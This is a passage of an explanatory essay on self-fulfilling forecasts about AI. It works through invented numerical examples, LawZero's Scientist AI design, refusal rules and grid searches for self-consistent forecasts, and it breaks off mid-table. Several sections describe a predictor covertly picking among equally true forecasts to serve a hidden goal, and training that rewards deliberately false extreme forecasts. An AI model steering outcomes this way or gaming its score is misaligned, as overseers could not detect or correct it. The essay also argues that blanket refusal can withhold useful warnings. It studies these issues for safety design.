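# Reporting self-consistent forecasts instead of refusing questions about AI that the answer would influence

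## Questions about AI whose answers change the outcome

A reflexive question is a question whose published answer changes the probability of the event it asks about. Economic forecasts move markets, and election forecasts can change how many people vote. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two other examples in *Performative Prediction*. A traffic service that reports a quiet route sends drivers onto it, which makes the report false. A video site that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Machine-learning researchers study both effects under the name performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a situation where making the prediction "has the potential to change reality".

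Once the people who build and regulate AI trust a system that answers questions about AI's future, its answers can change that future. More than one answer may then be correct, because each would come true if announced, and the facts alone don't determine which one to give. A cautious designer might have the system openly refuse such questions and release no forecast. Whether there is a better option depends on how the forecast affects the event.

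### Predictors that only answer questions

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world and takes no other action. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a predictor given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 might return 0.05. Researchers call a predictor non-agentic when its answers don't serve any goals of its own.

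The Scientist AI programme of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, has a detailed plan for building a disinterested AI predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a Predictor on a fixed dataset that marks every record as either an observed fact or something somebody said, so that it learns to judge claims instead of imitating the people who make them. During training, nothing that happens after the Predictor answers may reward or penalise it, a requirement they call consequence-invariance. In deployment, a layer of ordinary code called the Scaffold decides what to release and can return "noprediction" when answering looks too harmful compared with staying silent. Any agency the whole system needs is supposed to be in that code, where people can audit it.

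The reasoning behind this split is that agency has three parts, which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) identify in *The Scientist AI* as affordances (the means of affecting the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit the first two while pursuing the third. But a forecast that powerful people act on is an affordance no matter how carefully the system that produces it is trained, and the only way to remove that affordance completely is to stop publishing the forecasts.

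### Why questions about AI are reflexive

An AI company decides how much computing power to buy, when to release a model and whether to accept a limit on its work partly by guessing what its rivals will do. A government deciding whether to legislate makes similar guesses about the companies and about other governments. If all of them consult the same predictor and believe it, the same forecast influences all of their decisions. The economics paper *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models the general situation, in which a decision-maker uses a forecast to set policy and the forecaster knows that the outcome therefore depends on the forecast.

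This argument only describes a mechanism by which a forecast could change the outcome. How much a forecast would influence an AI developer is an empirical question, and for many forecasts the effect could be very small. The problem grows with the predictor's authority, so it mostly concerns predictors that are better than today's, or at least more widely believed.

Whether a forecast makes the predicted outcome more or less likely depends on how its audience responds. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people choosing between cooperating and defecting into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A developer that would sign a safety agreement if its competitors did too is a tracker. If an industry of trackers is told that an agreement is likely, it becomes likelier. A government that relaxes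 because a forecast indicates that everyone else has the danger under control is acting like a hermit, and forecasts given to a population of hermits are self-defeating. Warnings can be self-defeating too. If a trusted predictor announced a high probability that an AI system would cause a major blackout next year, grid operators would presumably take precautions, and the probability would fall.

### Private and public predictions

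As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would prompt people to act in ways that changed the outcome.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave the formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events because nobody acts on them, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction could still come true, and worked out the answer for market prices. In a paper the same year, Herbert Simon did so for election forecasts, where voters may switch to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect).

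The reaction curve g(p) gives the probability that an event would happen if p were published as the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent when g(p) = p, which means it is still right after everybody has read it and reacted. Such a forecast is called a fixed point of g. On a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the self-consistent forecasts are where the curve meets the diagonal.

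The 1954 result is that at least one such place exists whenever the curve is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. To prove this for a single probability, let h(p) = g(p) − p, the difference between the event's probability once the forecast is made and the forecast itself. Because g(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so h(0) is at least 0 and h(1) is at most 0. Since h is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there g(p) = p. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used L. E. J. Brouwer's more general fixed-point theorem, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the one-dimensional case needs only the intermediate value theorem from introductory calculus. They illustrate Simon's argument with a pencil drawing, in which nobody can join the left edge of the square to the right edge without lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

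So Morgenstern was wrong that feedback makes correct public forecasts impossible in principle. But the theorem gives less than a forecaster would like.

A self-consistent forecast may not exist if the outcome's probability jumps as the forecast changes, and policies often have thresholds that cause such jumps. Suppose a government promises to force developers to sign an agreement only if the published forecast of their signing falls below 0.5. The probability of signing might then be 0.9 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other forecast, so no forecast would equal the probability it produces. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different obstacle in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of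 data.

The theorem also doesn't show how to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera stresses that a forecaster would have to know a great deal, including how far the audience will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief produces a different curve. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers proved that a fixed point exists but gave no efficient method for finding it, and he supplies one for predictors that can learn from many past cases. He also shows that a forecast can pass every test of self-consistency and still be nearly worthless. In his construction, the predictions match the outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation in them.

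The theorem also does not guarantee that there is only one such forecast. For a predictor meant to have no preferences, this limitation causes the most trouble.

### An invented example

Take the question "Will the leading AI developers sign a binding limit on training runs by the end of 2028?" A training run is the long computation that produces a new model, and the limit would cap its size. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the reaction curve has three straight pieces:

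- g(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, for p up to 0.4
- g(p) = 0.3 + 2(p − 0.4), for p from 0.4 to 0.6
- g(p) = 0.7 + 0.5(p − 0.6), for p above 0.6

The developers here are mostly trackers. When the forecast is low, few of them expect the agreement to succeed, and a slightly higher forecast changes little. A small increase also changes little when the forecast is already high. In the middle, they watch one another closely, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the probability of signing by two percentage points.

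Setting g(p) = p on each piece gives three self-consistent forecasts. On the first piece, 0.1 + 0.5p = p gives p = 0.2. On the second, 0.3 + 2(p − 0.4) = p gives p = 0.5, and the third gives p = 0.8. The agreement has a 20 per cent chance if the predictor publishes 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance if it publishes 0.8, so both forecasts are truthful.

The middle forecast, 0.5, also comes true if published exactly, but forecasts that start near it move away. If the predictor publishes a number, works out the new probability now that people have read it, publishes that, and repeats, then starting from 0.49 gives 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34, 0.27 and on down towards 0.2, while starting from 0.51 gives 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.73 and on up towards 0.8. A fixed point is stable if repeated re-forecasting from nearby returns to it and unstable if it moves away, so 0.2 and 0.8 are stable and 0.5 is unstable.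 Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope of the curve, which is 0.5 around the outer two and 2 around the middle one. More generally, a fixed point is stable if the slope there is between −1 and 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) also observes that where repeated re-forecasting ends up depends on accidents such as the starting point.

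Stability matters even if the predictor publishes only once, because no predictor will know the curve exactly. If it aims for 0.2 but publishes 0.22, the true probability becomes 0.21 and the forecast is off by one point. If it aims for 0.5 but publishes 0.52, the true probability becomes 0.54, which is further from 0.5 than the forecast was.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example with the same structure, in which a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. The slopes at these values are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so the middle value is again the unstable one.

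The invented case includes two more probabilities. If the answer had no effect on anyone, the agreement would have a probability of 0.35, which is the if-ignored forecast. If the predictor visibly refuses, the probability is 0.30, which is the refusal baseline. The refusal baseline is lower because developers who know that the system stays silent when its answer might do damage could read the silence as a bad sign for the agreement, and a few would be discouraged.

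Neither number is self-consistent. If a predictor privately worked out 0.35 and then published it, publication would change the probability to g(0.35) = 0.275, making an honest forecast wrong.

### How trust multiplies the answers

Some questions have only one self-consistent forecast. The reaction curve can cross the diagonal only once if it slopes downwards throughout, as it would for a warning that prompts precautions, or if it slopes upwards with a slope that is always below 1. Several self-consistent forecasts are possible only if, somewhere along the curve, the audience reacts at least point for point to changes in the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a corresponding theorem for machine-learning models, that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point when the population's sensitivity to the model is below a certain threshold.

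That sensitivity increases with trust in the predictor. If, in the invented case, there is only an even chance that developers pay the predictor any attention, the probability of signing after a forecast of p is halfway between 0.35 and g(p). There is then exactly one self-consistent forecast, 0.30, which matches the refusal baseline by coincidence. The optimistic answer is no longer self-consistent, because too few people would act on it to make it true. It and the unstable answer return only when the chance that developers heed the forecast exceeds five in seven, about 71 per cent.

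A little-known forecaster can therefore often publish a number without having to choose among answers. But if every leading developer and government believed a system's forecasts, the system would face that choice on the questions where expectations about other people matter most, probably including those about agreements to limit AI development.

### Influence, and the choice of influence

Two worries about reflexive questions are easy to confuse. The first is that an answer influences the outcome at all, and the second is that the predictor can choose which influence to have.

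The half-trusted predictor has influence but no latitude. Its forecast of 0.30 makes an agreement five percentage points less likely than if nobody paid attention, but 0.30 was the only number that would still be right after publication. The fully trusted predictor also has latitude, because it can bring about a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 and be correct either way. A convenient measure of latitude is the steering range, which is the highest minus the lowest probability of the event that a presenter can bring about by choosing among the permitted reports. With 0.2 and 0.8 both permitted, the steering range is 0.6.

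Heitzig argues that only the predictor's choice between self-consistent answers is worth removing, not its influence. People consult a predictor to learn something and act on it, so a forecast that influenced nobody would be useless. That seems right for most questions, though influence can do harm even when the predictor has no choice. The only self-consistent answer to a question could set off a panic, for example, and a designer might reasonably withhold it. People can openly judge the consequences in a particular case like that. A system that quietly favours one self-consistent answer over another is much harder to catch, because every forecast it gives comes true.

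Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raised this danger for the Scientist AI itself in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. When several predictions would each be correct if the system made them, even a purely predictive AI can in effect choose among them. A hidden goal could influence that choice, so they called it critical that the system have only one valid probability for each query.

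Accuracy doesn't break the tie between 0.2 and 0.8 in the invented case. Forecasts are commonly graded by squared error, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error is 0.16 for both forecasts, even though an agreement is probable under one and improbable under the other. Publishing 0.5 has a higher expected error, 0.25, but only because an event with even odds is harder to predict.

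Training a system to minimise that error after publication would be worse than leaving the tie alone. Publishing 1 would raise the probability of signing to 0.9 and reduce the expected error to 0.10. Publishing 0 would lower the probability to 0.1 and give the same expected error. Both forecasts are false, yet both have a lower expected error than any self-consistent forecast, because a more extreme announcement makes the event more predictable. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome can stop doing so when they do.

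Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. In the 2026 design, the Predictor treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, something done to the world from outside. It estimates how likely the event would be if the number p were published, which has a single answer for each p. These answers form the reaction curve, but the Predictor does not choose which point on the curve becomes the forecast. When several points are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues have the Scaffold choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit.

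This moves the choice out of a neural network and into readable code, which is a gain, but somebody still has to write the criteria. One criterion they mention is to prefer the safer of the candidate answers. For the training-run question, whoever writes the code would have to decide whether the world is safer with or without a binding limit, which is roughly what the developers and governments were arguing about when they consulted the predictor.

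A predictor that refuses to answer avoids choosing between 0.2 and 0.8, but it gives the asker no information and moves the event's probability to 0.30. There are four main alternatives. The predictor can list every self-consistent forecast, which in the example means publishing 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 together. It can report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one, with the range fixed by a rule chosen in advance. It can publish the if-ignored forecast of 0.35, labelled as the probability the event would have if the answer affected nobody. Or it can give a paired forecast, with one probability if the report is published and another if it is not.

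## What refusing to answer does

In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor answers every valid question, and only the Scaffold can return "noprediction". Refusals therefore follow an explicit rule, and the one Bengio and colleagues propose is precise enough to work through in a numerical example.

### The release rule

The designers first name a harmful event. This is a value judgement, and the theory takes it as given. For each question, the Scaffold then goes through four steps:

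1. It picks a candidate forecast q that is at least approximately self-consistent.
2. It queries the Predictor for the probability of the harm if it releases q.
3. It queries the Predictor for the probability of the harm if it returns "noprediction" to this one question and handles all others as usual.
4. It withholds q if the first probability exceeds the second by a set threshold or more.

The comparison uses log-odds. An event with probability x has odds of x/(1 − x), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, L(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). With α as the threshold, the rule is:

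- withhold q if L(harm if released) − L(harm if withheld) ≥ α

Suppose the harm has a probability of 1.0 per cent if the Scaffold withholds the forecast and 1.5 per cent if it releases it. The log-odds are about −4.60 and −4.18, an increase of about 0.41. A threshold of 0.4 withholds the forecast and a threshold of 0.5 releases it. The rule counts any decrease as zero, so a forecast that makes the harm less likely passes under any positive threshold. (A threshold of exactly zero would refuse every question, since zero meets it.)

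For rare events, log-odds track proportional changes in probability. If the probability of a harm rises from one in a million to one and a half in a million, its log-odds rise by about 0.41. A rise from 30 to 30.5 per cent increases the log-odds by only 0.02, though it adds far more expected harm. The rule is therefore stricter about a given increase in the probability of a rare catastrophe than about the same increase for a harm that is already likely.

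LawZero illustrates it with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of a designated harm if the user learns this, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction". But the rule counts only the risk that the answer adds. If the harm had a 29 per cent chance anyway, the increase under the formula would be about 0.05 and the Scaffold would give the answer.

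The effects of separate answers can accumulate. Ten forecasts that each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.3 would all be allowed under a threshold of 0.4, but if their effects added up, they would raise its probability from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggest dividing a risk budget among the releases. They leave the details to future work.

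They also prefer abstention in safety-critical uses when the Predictor is very uncertain. Heitzig suggests building this in by having the guardrail use a range of harm probabilities and choose between deploying, abstaining and deferring. If the probability of harm might be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent after release, against 1.0 per cent after a refusal, the log-odds of harm increase by between 0.18 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 falls inside that range, so a person would presumably decide whether to release the forecast.

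### Harm and reflexivity are different tests

This rule doesn't check whether a forecast changes the event it is about. It blocks the toxin question, which isn't reflexive because the answer has no effect on the chemistry. The training-run question is highly reflexive, but the rule would allow a forecast of either 0.2 or 0.8 if the designated harm is a major blackout and neither forecast makes one more likely. Refusing all reflexive questions is a separate policy, and it would block many more questions about the future of AI.

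That policy needs a test for whether an answer would influence the outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) is about detecting, by intervention, whether an outcome depends on the prediction as well as on the facts of the case. An earlier approach it describes assumes that similar cases respond similarly to the same prediction, provided no hidden factor interferes. That could work for a hospital with thousands of patients, but there are far fewer international agreements on training runs. The Predictor would have to rely on its own estimate of the reaction curve, g(p), and refuse when g(p) varies too much as p goes from 0 to 1. In the invented example, g(p) varies from 0.1 to 0.9.

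Somebody also has to decide how much influence is too much. Most widely read forecasts about AI probably change something slightly, so allowing no influence at all would mean refusing to give nearly all of them. A blanket policy would also require the half-trusted predictor to refuse, even though it has only one self-consistent forecast, because the probability of signing still ranges from 0.225 to 0.625 depending on what it publishes.

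A narrower policy would be to refuse only when a question has several self-consistent forecasts. This fits the worry about latitude better, but a refusal would then reveal that there are several.

### When silence is not the safe option

Bengio and colleagues make their rule conditional on withholding being the conservative option, meaning that little happens if the system says nothing. They write that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risks, and that a guardrail judging an action needs a safe default action to fall back on.

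The condition fails when the asker has to act regardless. A regulator with a legal deadline to approve or reject a new model will decide even without a forecast, so refusing to forecast only leaves it with less information.

The rule also fails when a refusal causes alarm. Suppose the chance of some harm is 1.0 per cent if nobody asks, 3.0 per cent after a visible refusal, and 3.5 per cent after the forecast. The rule compares the last two, finds an increase of 0.16 in log-odds, and allows the forecast to be released. Compared with nobody asking, the increase is 1.28. Releasing the forecast may still be defensible, since the question can't be un-asked and a refusal would cause most of the increase anyway, but a small increase under the rule no longer means that the forecast is harmless.

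A worse problem with refusing every reflexive question is that it blocks warnings that would reduce harm. Suppose the risk of a blackout is 10 per cent if no forecast is published, but a warning would prompt precautions, making 6 per cent the only self-consistent forecast. A forecaster following the harm rule would publish that forecast because doing so lowers the risk. Under the blanket policy, the forecaster would withhold it because publishing changes the risk, leaving the risk at 10 per cent.

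### The case for refusing

Even so, refusal is simple to specify, and an auditor can check it without understanding the Predictor, by confirming that the log contains only "noprediction" for every question the policy covers. Checking that a published forecast of 0.2 came from a fair procedure is much harder.

Refusing to answer also leaves the predictor no number to choose. If "noprediction" is the only permitted report, the predictor can bring about only one probability, here 0.30, so the steering range is zero. This holds only if refusal is compulsory. A Scaffold that may either refuse or publish 0.8 can bring about a probability of 0.30 or 0.80, a steering range of 0.5.

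Refusing to answer removes a forecast's influence, and there is some experimental evidence that this influence is real. In a study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants completed the same choice task five times, and after each round they learned what the AI had predicted, what they had chosen and the outcome. The accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, even though the AI's method of predicting stayed fixed, because the participants had adapted to the predictions. This was a small laboratory task about people's own choices, so a company with a strategy department may well react differently to a forecast about its industry.

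The study also suggests how the problem could grow. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI was good at predicting and trust it more. In the training-run example, greater trust makes the optimistic forecast self-consistent again. A predictor that refuses to answer such questions gets no undeserved credit from them.

### What people learn from a refusal

People react to a visible refusal too, and Heitzig's method takes that reaction as a starting point. In the invented example, the refusal baseline is five points below the if-ignored forecast, a small difference compared with the 60 points between the two stable forecasts. But the size of the refusal's effect depends on what developers take it to mean, which depends on when the system refuses.

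The harm rule makes silence informative because it tests the particular forecast that the Scaffold is about to release. Suppose the designated harm is an accident during an unrestrained race to build larger models, and that forecasting a 0.2 probability of an agreement would intensify the race, while forecasting 0.8 would not. The Scaffold then publishes a forecast of 0.8 but withholds one of 0.2. Developers who work this out will read "noprediction" as 0.2 and react accordingly, so the probability of an agreement becomes g(0.2), which is 0.2. Refusing therefore has the same effect as publishing the forecast. A Predictor that modelled the developers correctly would predict that withholding no longer reduced the harm, and under the rule the Scaffold would then release the 0.2.

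Database privacy researchers have run into the same difficulty. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, in which a database holds three secret numbers and refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. The largest must be at least 5, since the sum is 15. If it were more than 5, the answer wouldn't show which of the three it was, so the database would have had no reason to refuse. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

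Refusals can also give away information when combined with answers. In another of Nissim's examples, the secrets are numbers between 0 and 100, and the database must not let anybody learn any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, from which the user can infer that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two are at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

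Readers can similarly infer a forecast that a system refuses to give. If it gives a 15 per cent chance of an agreement by the end of 2027 and a 25 per cent chance by the end of 2029, but refuses to give one for the end of 2028, the missing number is roughly between the two, because an agreement signed by one date will also have been signed by any later date.

People don't always draw such conclusions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to act on what they saw. The first players tended to disclose favourable information and hide the rest, and without repeated feedback, many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence. A member of the public who sees one "noprediction" may infer little from it. But a developer that submits hundreds of questions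 a year gets plenty of feedback and can learn what the refusals mean, so the organisations whose reactions matter most probably learn the most from selective refusal.

### Refusing by a fixed rule

The database researchers solve this by making the refusal depend only on things the asker already knows. Shmatikov calls an auditor simulatable if somebody with no access to the data could reproduce its decisions from the questions and past answers alone. After giving the sum as 15, such an auditor would refuse to reveal the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because the answer would expose one possible set of them, so the refusal reveals nothing. The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the numbers are 3, 5 and 7, though answering would have been safe in that case.

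A predictor could do the equivalent by using only the wording of a question to decide whether to answer, before computing any forecast. The operators could publish a list of topics, such as agreements between AI developers, on which the system always returns "noprediction". Developers could then infer from a refusal only that the topic was on the list. If they understood this, they would have no reason to take a refusal as a bad sign, and the refusal baseline should move back from 0.30 towards 0.35.

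The policy of refusing only when several forecasts are self-consistent fails this test, because the number of such forecasts depends on facts that the Predictor has estimated and the asker hasn't. Developers would learn from a refusal that the outcome depends on what they expect of one another. They might find that useful, or even encouraging, but the refusal was supposed to give them no information.

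An AI that refuses every question on a list of topics avoids this by refusing too much. It withholds the forecasts that have only one self-consistent value, and if the list includes accidents, it withholds the blackout warning too. Somebody must also decide what the list covers, for instance whether a question about next year's chip exports counts as a question about an AI agreement.

### Where the askers go instead

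A developer that is refused an estimate of what its rivals will do still needs one to plan its next training run. It may turn to its own analysts, a prediction market, or a chatbot trained to please its users. How many askers would switch, and to what, is an empirical question.

If people turn to several competing forecasters instead, refusal may work rather well, because each forecaster would get only part of the attention and might never be trusted enough to make the optimistic forecast self-consistent. If most people turn to the same substitute and believe it, that substitute chooses between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, possibly with no audited criteria for choosing and no training against hidden goals.

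*Performative Power in Science* gives a more general reason to doubt that fewer influential forecasts are always better. It argues that when people with uniform views gain more power than their knowledge warrants, the remedy may sometimes be more performative effects. A careful predictor that published its forecasts could counterbalance a careless one that everybody believed. A fixed topic list would prevent it from answering even then, because a rule based only on a question's wording can't account for who else is answering.

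## Finding and listing the self-consistent forecasts

The most direct alternative to refusing is to publish every forecast that would come true if published. For the training-run question, that means publishing 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 together. The predictor doesn't have to favour any of them, and the developers learn that the outcome depends heavily on what they expect of one another.

In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor estimates the reaction curve, and ordinary code in the Scaffold then searches the curve for self-consistent forecasts.

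### Estimating the reaction curve

Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the Predictor how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many different values of q. Bengio and colleagues write the condition that a self-consistent forecast has to meet as:

- q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q(y | x) is the Predictor's probability for the statement y given the background x, and Q̃(y | x) is the number that the Scaffold releases. The "do" marks the release as an intervention.

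Without the "do", the method would fail, because a forecast is also evidence about the developers. An outsider who sees a well-informed system forecast 0.8 will suspect that it has encouraging information about them. If the Predictor treated its own hypothetical answers this way, it would estimate how often agreements get signed in situations where it has good reason to answer 0.8. If it is calibrated, meaning that its 80 per cent forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time, that estimate is 0.8. The estimate for 0.3 would likewise be 0.3, so every number would look self-consistent. In the 2026 design, setting the released number can change the Predictor's beliefs about later events but not about earlier ones. The developers' intentions before publication are therefore the same for every q, and only their reactions differ.

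Learning those reactions from data is hard. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a predictive model usually gives the same prediction to every case with the same features, so the effect of the prediction can't be separated from the effect of the features. For example, a school that helps every pupil with a high predicted risk of dropping out has no similar pupils with a low prediction to compare them with. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify three situations in which the effect can be estimated from data: when somebody has randomised the predictions, when the model was overparameterised (it had more adjustable parameters than the data could pin down), and when the predictions took only a few discrete values. All three require a record of the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how, with such a record,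 estimating the curve becomes an ordinary learning problem in which a model predicts the outcome from the features and the earlier prediction.

This doesn't help much with a one-off event like the training-run agreement, and randomising would also mean publishing forecasts that are false by the system's own estimate. The curve would have to come from the Predictor's general understanding of cause and effect. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They also require the Predictor to explain future events by mechanisms it has already used to explain past ones. Nobody knows how well lessons from toy situations would carry over to a negotiation between AI companies.

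Checking the estimates is harder still. If the Scaffold publishes 0.2, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had published 0.8. At most one point on the curve can be tested, and only against a single yes-or-no outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such counterfactuals an open problem.

### Searching a grid of 101 values

Given a way to query the curve, the search for a yes/no question is simple:

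1. Query the Predictor for g(q) at q = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
2. Subtract q from each answer to get h(q) = g(q) − q.
3. Mark every q where h is zero, and every pair of neighbours between which h changes sign.
4. Query the midpoint of each marked pair, keep the half in which the sign changes, and repeat. Seven rounds narrow a gap of 0.01 to less than 0.0001.
5. Query the number found once more, to confirm that g equals it and that the curve hasn't simply jumped across the diagonal.
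6. Estimate the slope from points on either side, and label the forecast stable if the slope is between −1 and 1.

In the invented example, h is 0.005 at 0.19, zero at 0.20 and −0.005 at 0.21. Over the same range, g rises from 0.195 to 0.205, a slope of 0.5, so 0.20 goes on the list as stable. The same check at 0.50 gives a slope of 2, so 0.50 goes on the list as unstable.

The Predictor only answers separate questions with one right answer each, and an auditor can rerun the rest from the log.

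A grid can miss crossings that come in pairs. If the curve dips below the diagonal and returns between 0.41 and 0.42, h has the same sign at both ends. A limit on the slope of h rules this out for most gaps, because the curve has to travel far enough to reach the diagonal and come back. In the example, the slope of h stays between -1 and 1, so a gap of 0.01 can't contain a crossing if h has the same sign at both ends and its absolute values there add up to more than 0.01.

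Quicker methods exist, but they return only one forecast. A binary search over the whole range would try 0.5 first, find that h is zero there, and stop at the unstable answer. Repeated re-forecasting from 0.35, the if-ignored forecast, would end at 0.2. Both answers are truthful, but the programmer's choice of method determines which one is reported, perhaps without the programmer noticing. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, describes how this could happen without a search. Operators keep asking a predictor the same question, and each time it accounts for how people will respond to its previous answer, until the answers settle on a fixed point that nobody was looking for.

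### Why the cost explodes

In steps of 0.01, a yes/no question needs about a hundred queries. With three possible outcomes, such as a binding limit, a voluntary limit or no limit, a forecast consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and there are 5,151 possible forecasts. Five outcomes give about 4.6 million, and ten give about 4.3 trillion.

No search method avoids this in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard it is to find even one self-consistent forecast. If the audience reacts less than one-for-one to changes in the prediction, repeated re-forecasting converges quickly. Once the reaction is slightly stronger than one-for-one, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. The paper also proves that any algorithm needs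 exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. The search therefore becomes hard at about the same strength of reaction that allows several self-consistent forecasts to exist.

These are worst-case results, and real audiences may well react in simpler ways. A designer can also stick to yes/no questions, where the grid always works. But forecasts published together can interact. A forecast for the training-run agreement and one for new export controls on chips might each be self-consistent alone, but both be wrong if published on the same day. Checking five yes/no forecasts jointly on the same grid would take about 10.5 billion queries.

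### Why not score the published number?

If we skipped the search and rewarded the Predictor for low error on whatever forecast it published, we would reward the fully trusted predictor for publishing 0 or 1. This problem can arise even when there aren't several self-consistent forecasts.

The half-trusted predictor has only one self-consistent forecast, 0.30, and its expected squared error after publishing it is 0.21. If it publishes 0.20 instead, the probability of signing falls to 0.275 and the expected squared error falls to 0.205. Training the predictor to minimize this error would therefore lead it to publish 0.20, which is 7.5 percentage points below the resulting probability of signing.

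The expected squared error after publishing p has two parts:

- g(p)(1 − g(p)) + (p − g(p))²

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast, and the second is the penalty for being inaccurate. The penalty is at its minimum at a self-consistent forecast, so a tiny move away barely increases it. The uncertainty changes at a rate of g′(p)(1 − 2g(p)), where g′ is the slope of the curve. Unless the slope is zero or the probability is exactly 0.5, a small move in one direction lowers the total.

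*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* extends this to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction curve on which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another number scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the curve arises, the best-scoring report is almost never a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1. The paper also shows that, for squared error on a yes/no question, the best-scoring report is wrong by at most the slope of the curve times the report's distance from 0.5. The half-trusted predictor's error equals this limit, 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

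For yes/no questions there are special scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, provided the designer knows how steep the curve can be. They are impractical, though, because the penalty for the same mistake has to vary enormously between one part of the range and another. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, these rules also still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, scored by squared error, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. (This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of five numbers.)

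A predictor can learn to be self-consistent in other ways, and Perdomo shows that this can be efficient when there are many cases. His method takes the cases one at a time, and before each prediction an algorithm looks for a number at which its past errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and similar predictions. After n cases it has n prediction rules, and the final predictor picks one at random for each forecast. The average gap between predictions and outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. That is about as fast as learning when predictions have no effect, and the method works even if the reaction curve has jumps.

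For the training-run question, though, n is 1, so a guarantee about averages over many cases means little. The method also produces only one predictor, and the list must include all the self-consistent forecasts. The grid is still the better tool here, but its results are only as accurate as the estimated curve.

### What an error in the curve does

Suppose the Predictor overestimates the curve by a small amount d near a self-consistent forecast p*, where the slope is s. The search then finds a number p at which the estimated curve meets the diagonal:

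- p* + s(p − p*) + d = p

Rearranging gives p − p* = d/(1 − s). With a slope of 0.5, the forecast moves by twice the error, so an overestimate of 0.03 moves the forecast from 0.2 to 0.26. If the Scaffold published 0.26 alone, the real probability would be g(0.26) = 0.23, and the forecast would be wrong by 0.03, the same as the original error.

The table shows what happens to the list if the Predictor overestimates the whole curve by the same amount, with estimates capped at 1.

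| Overestimate | Lower forecast | Middle forecast | Upper forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 0.11 | none | none | 1.00 |

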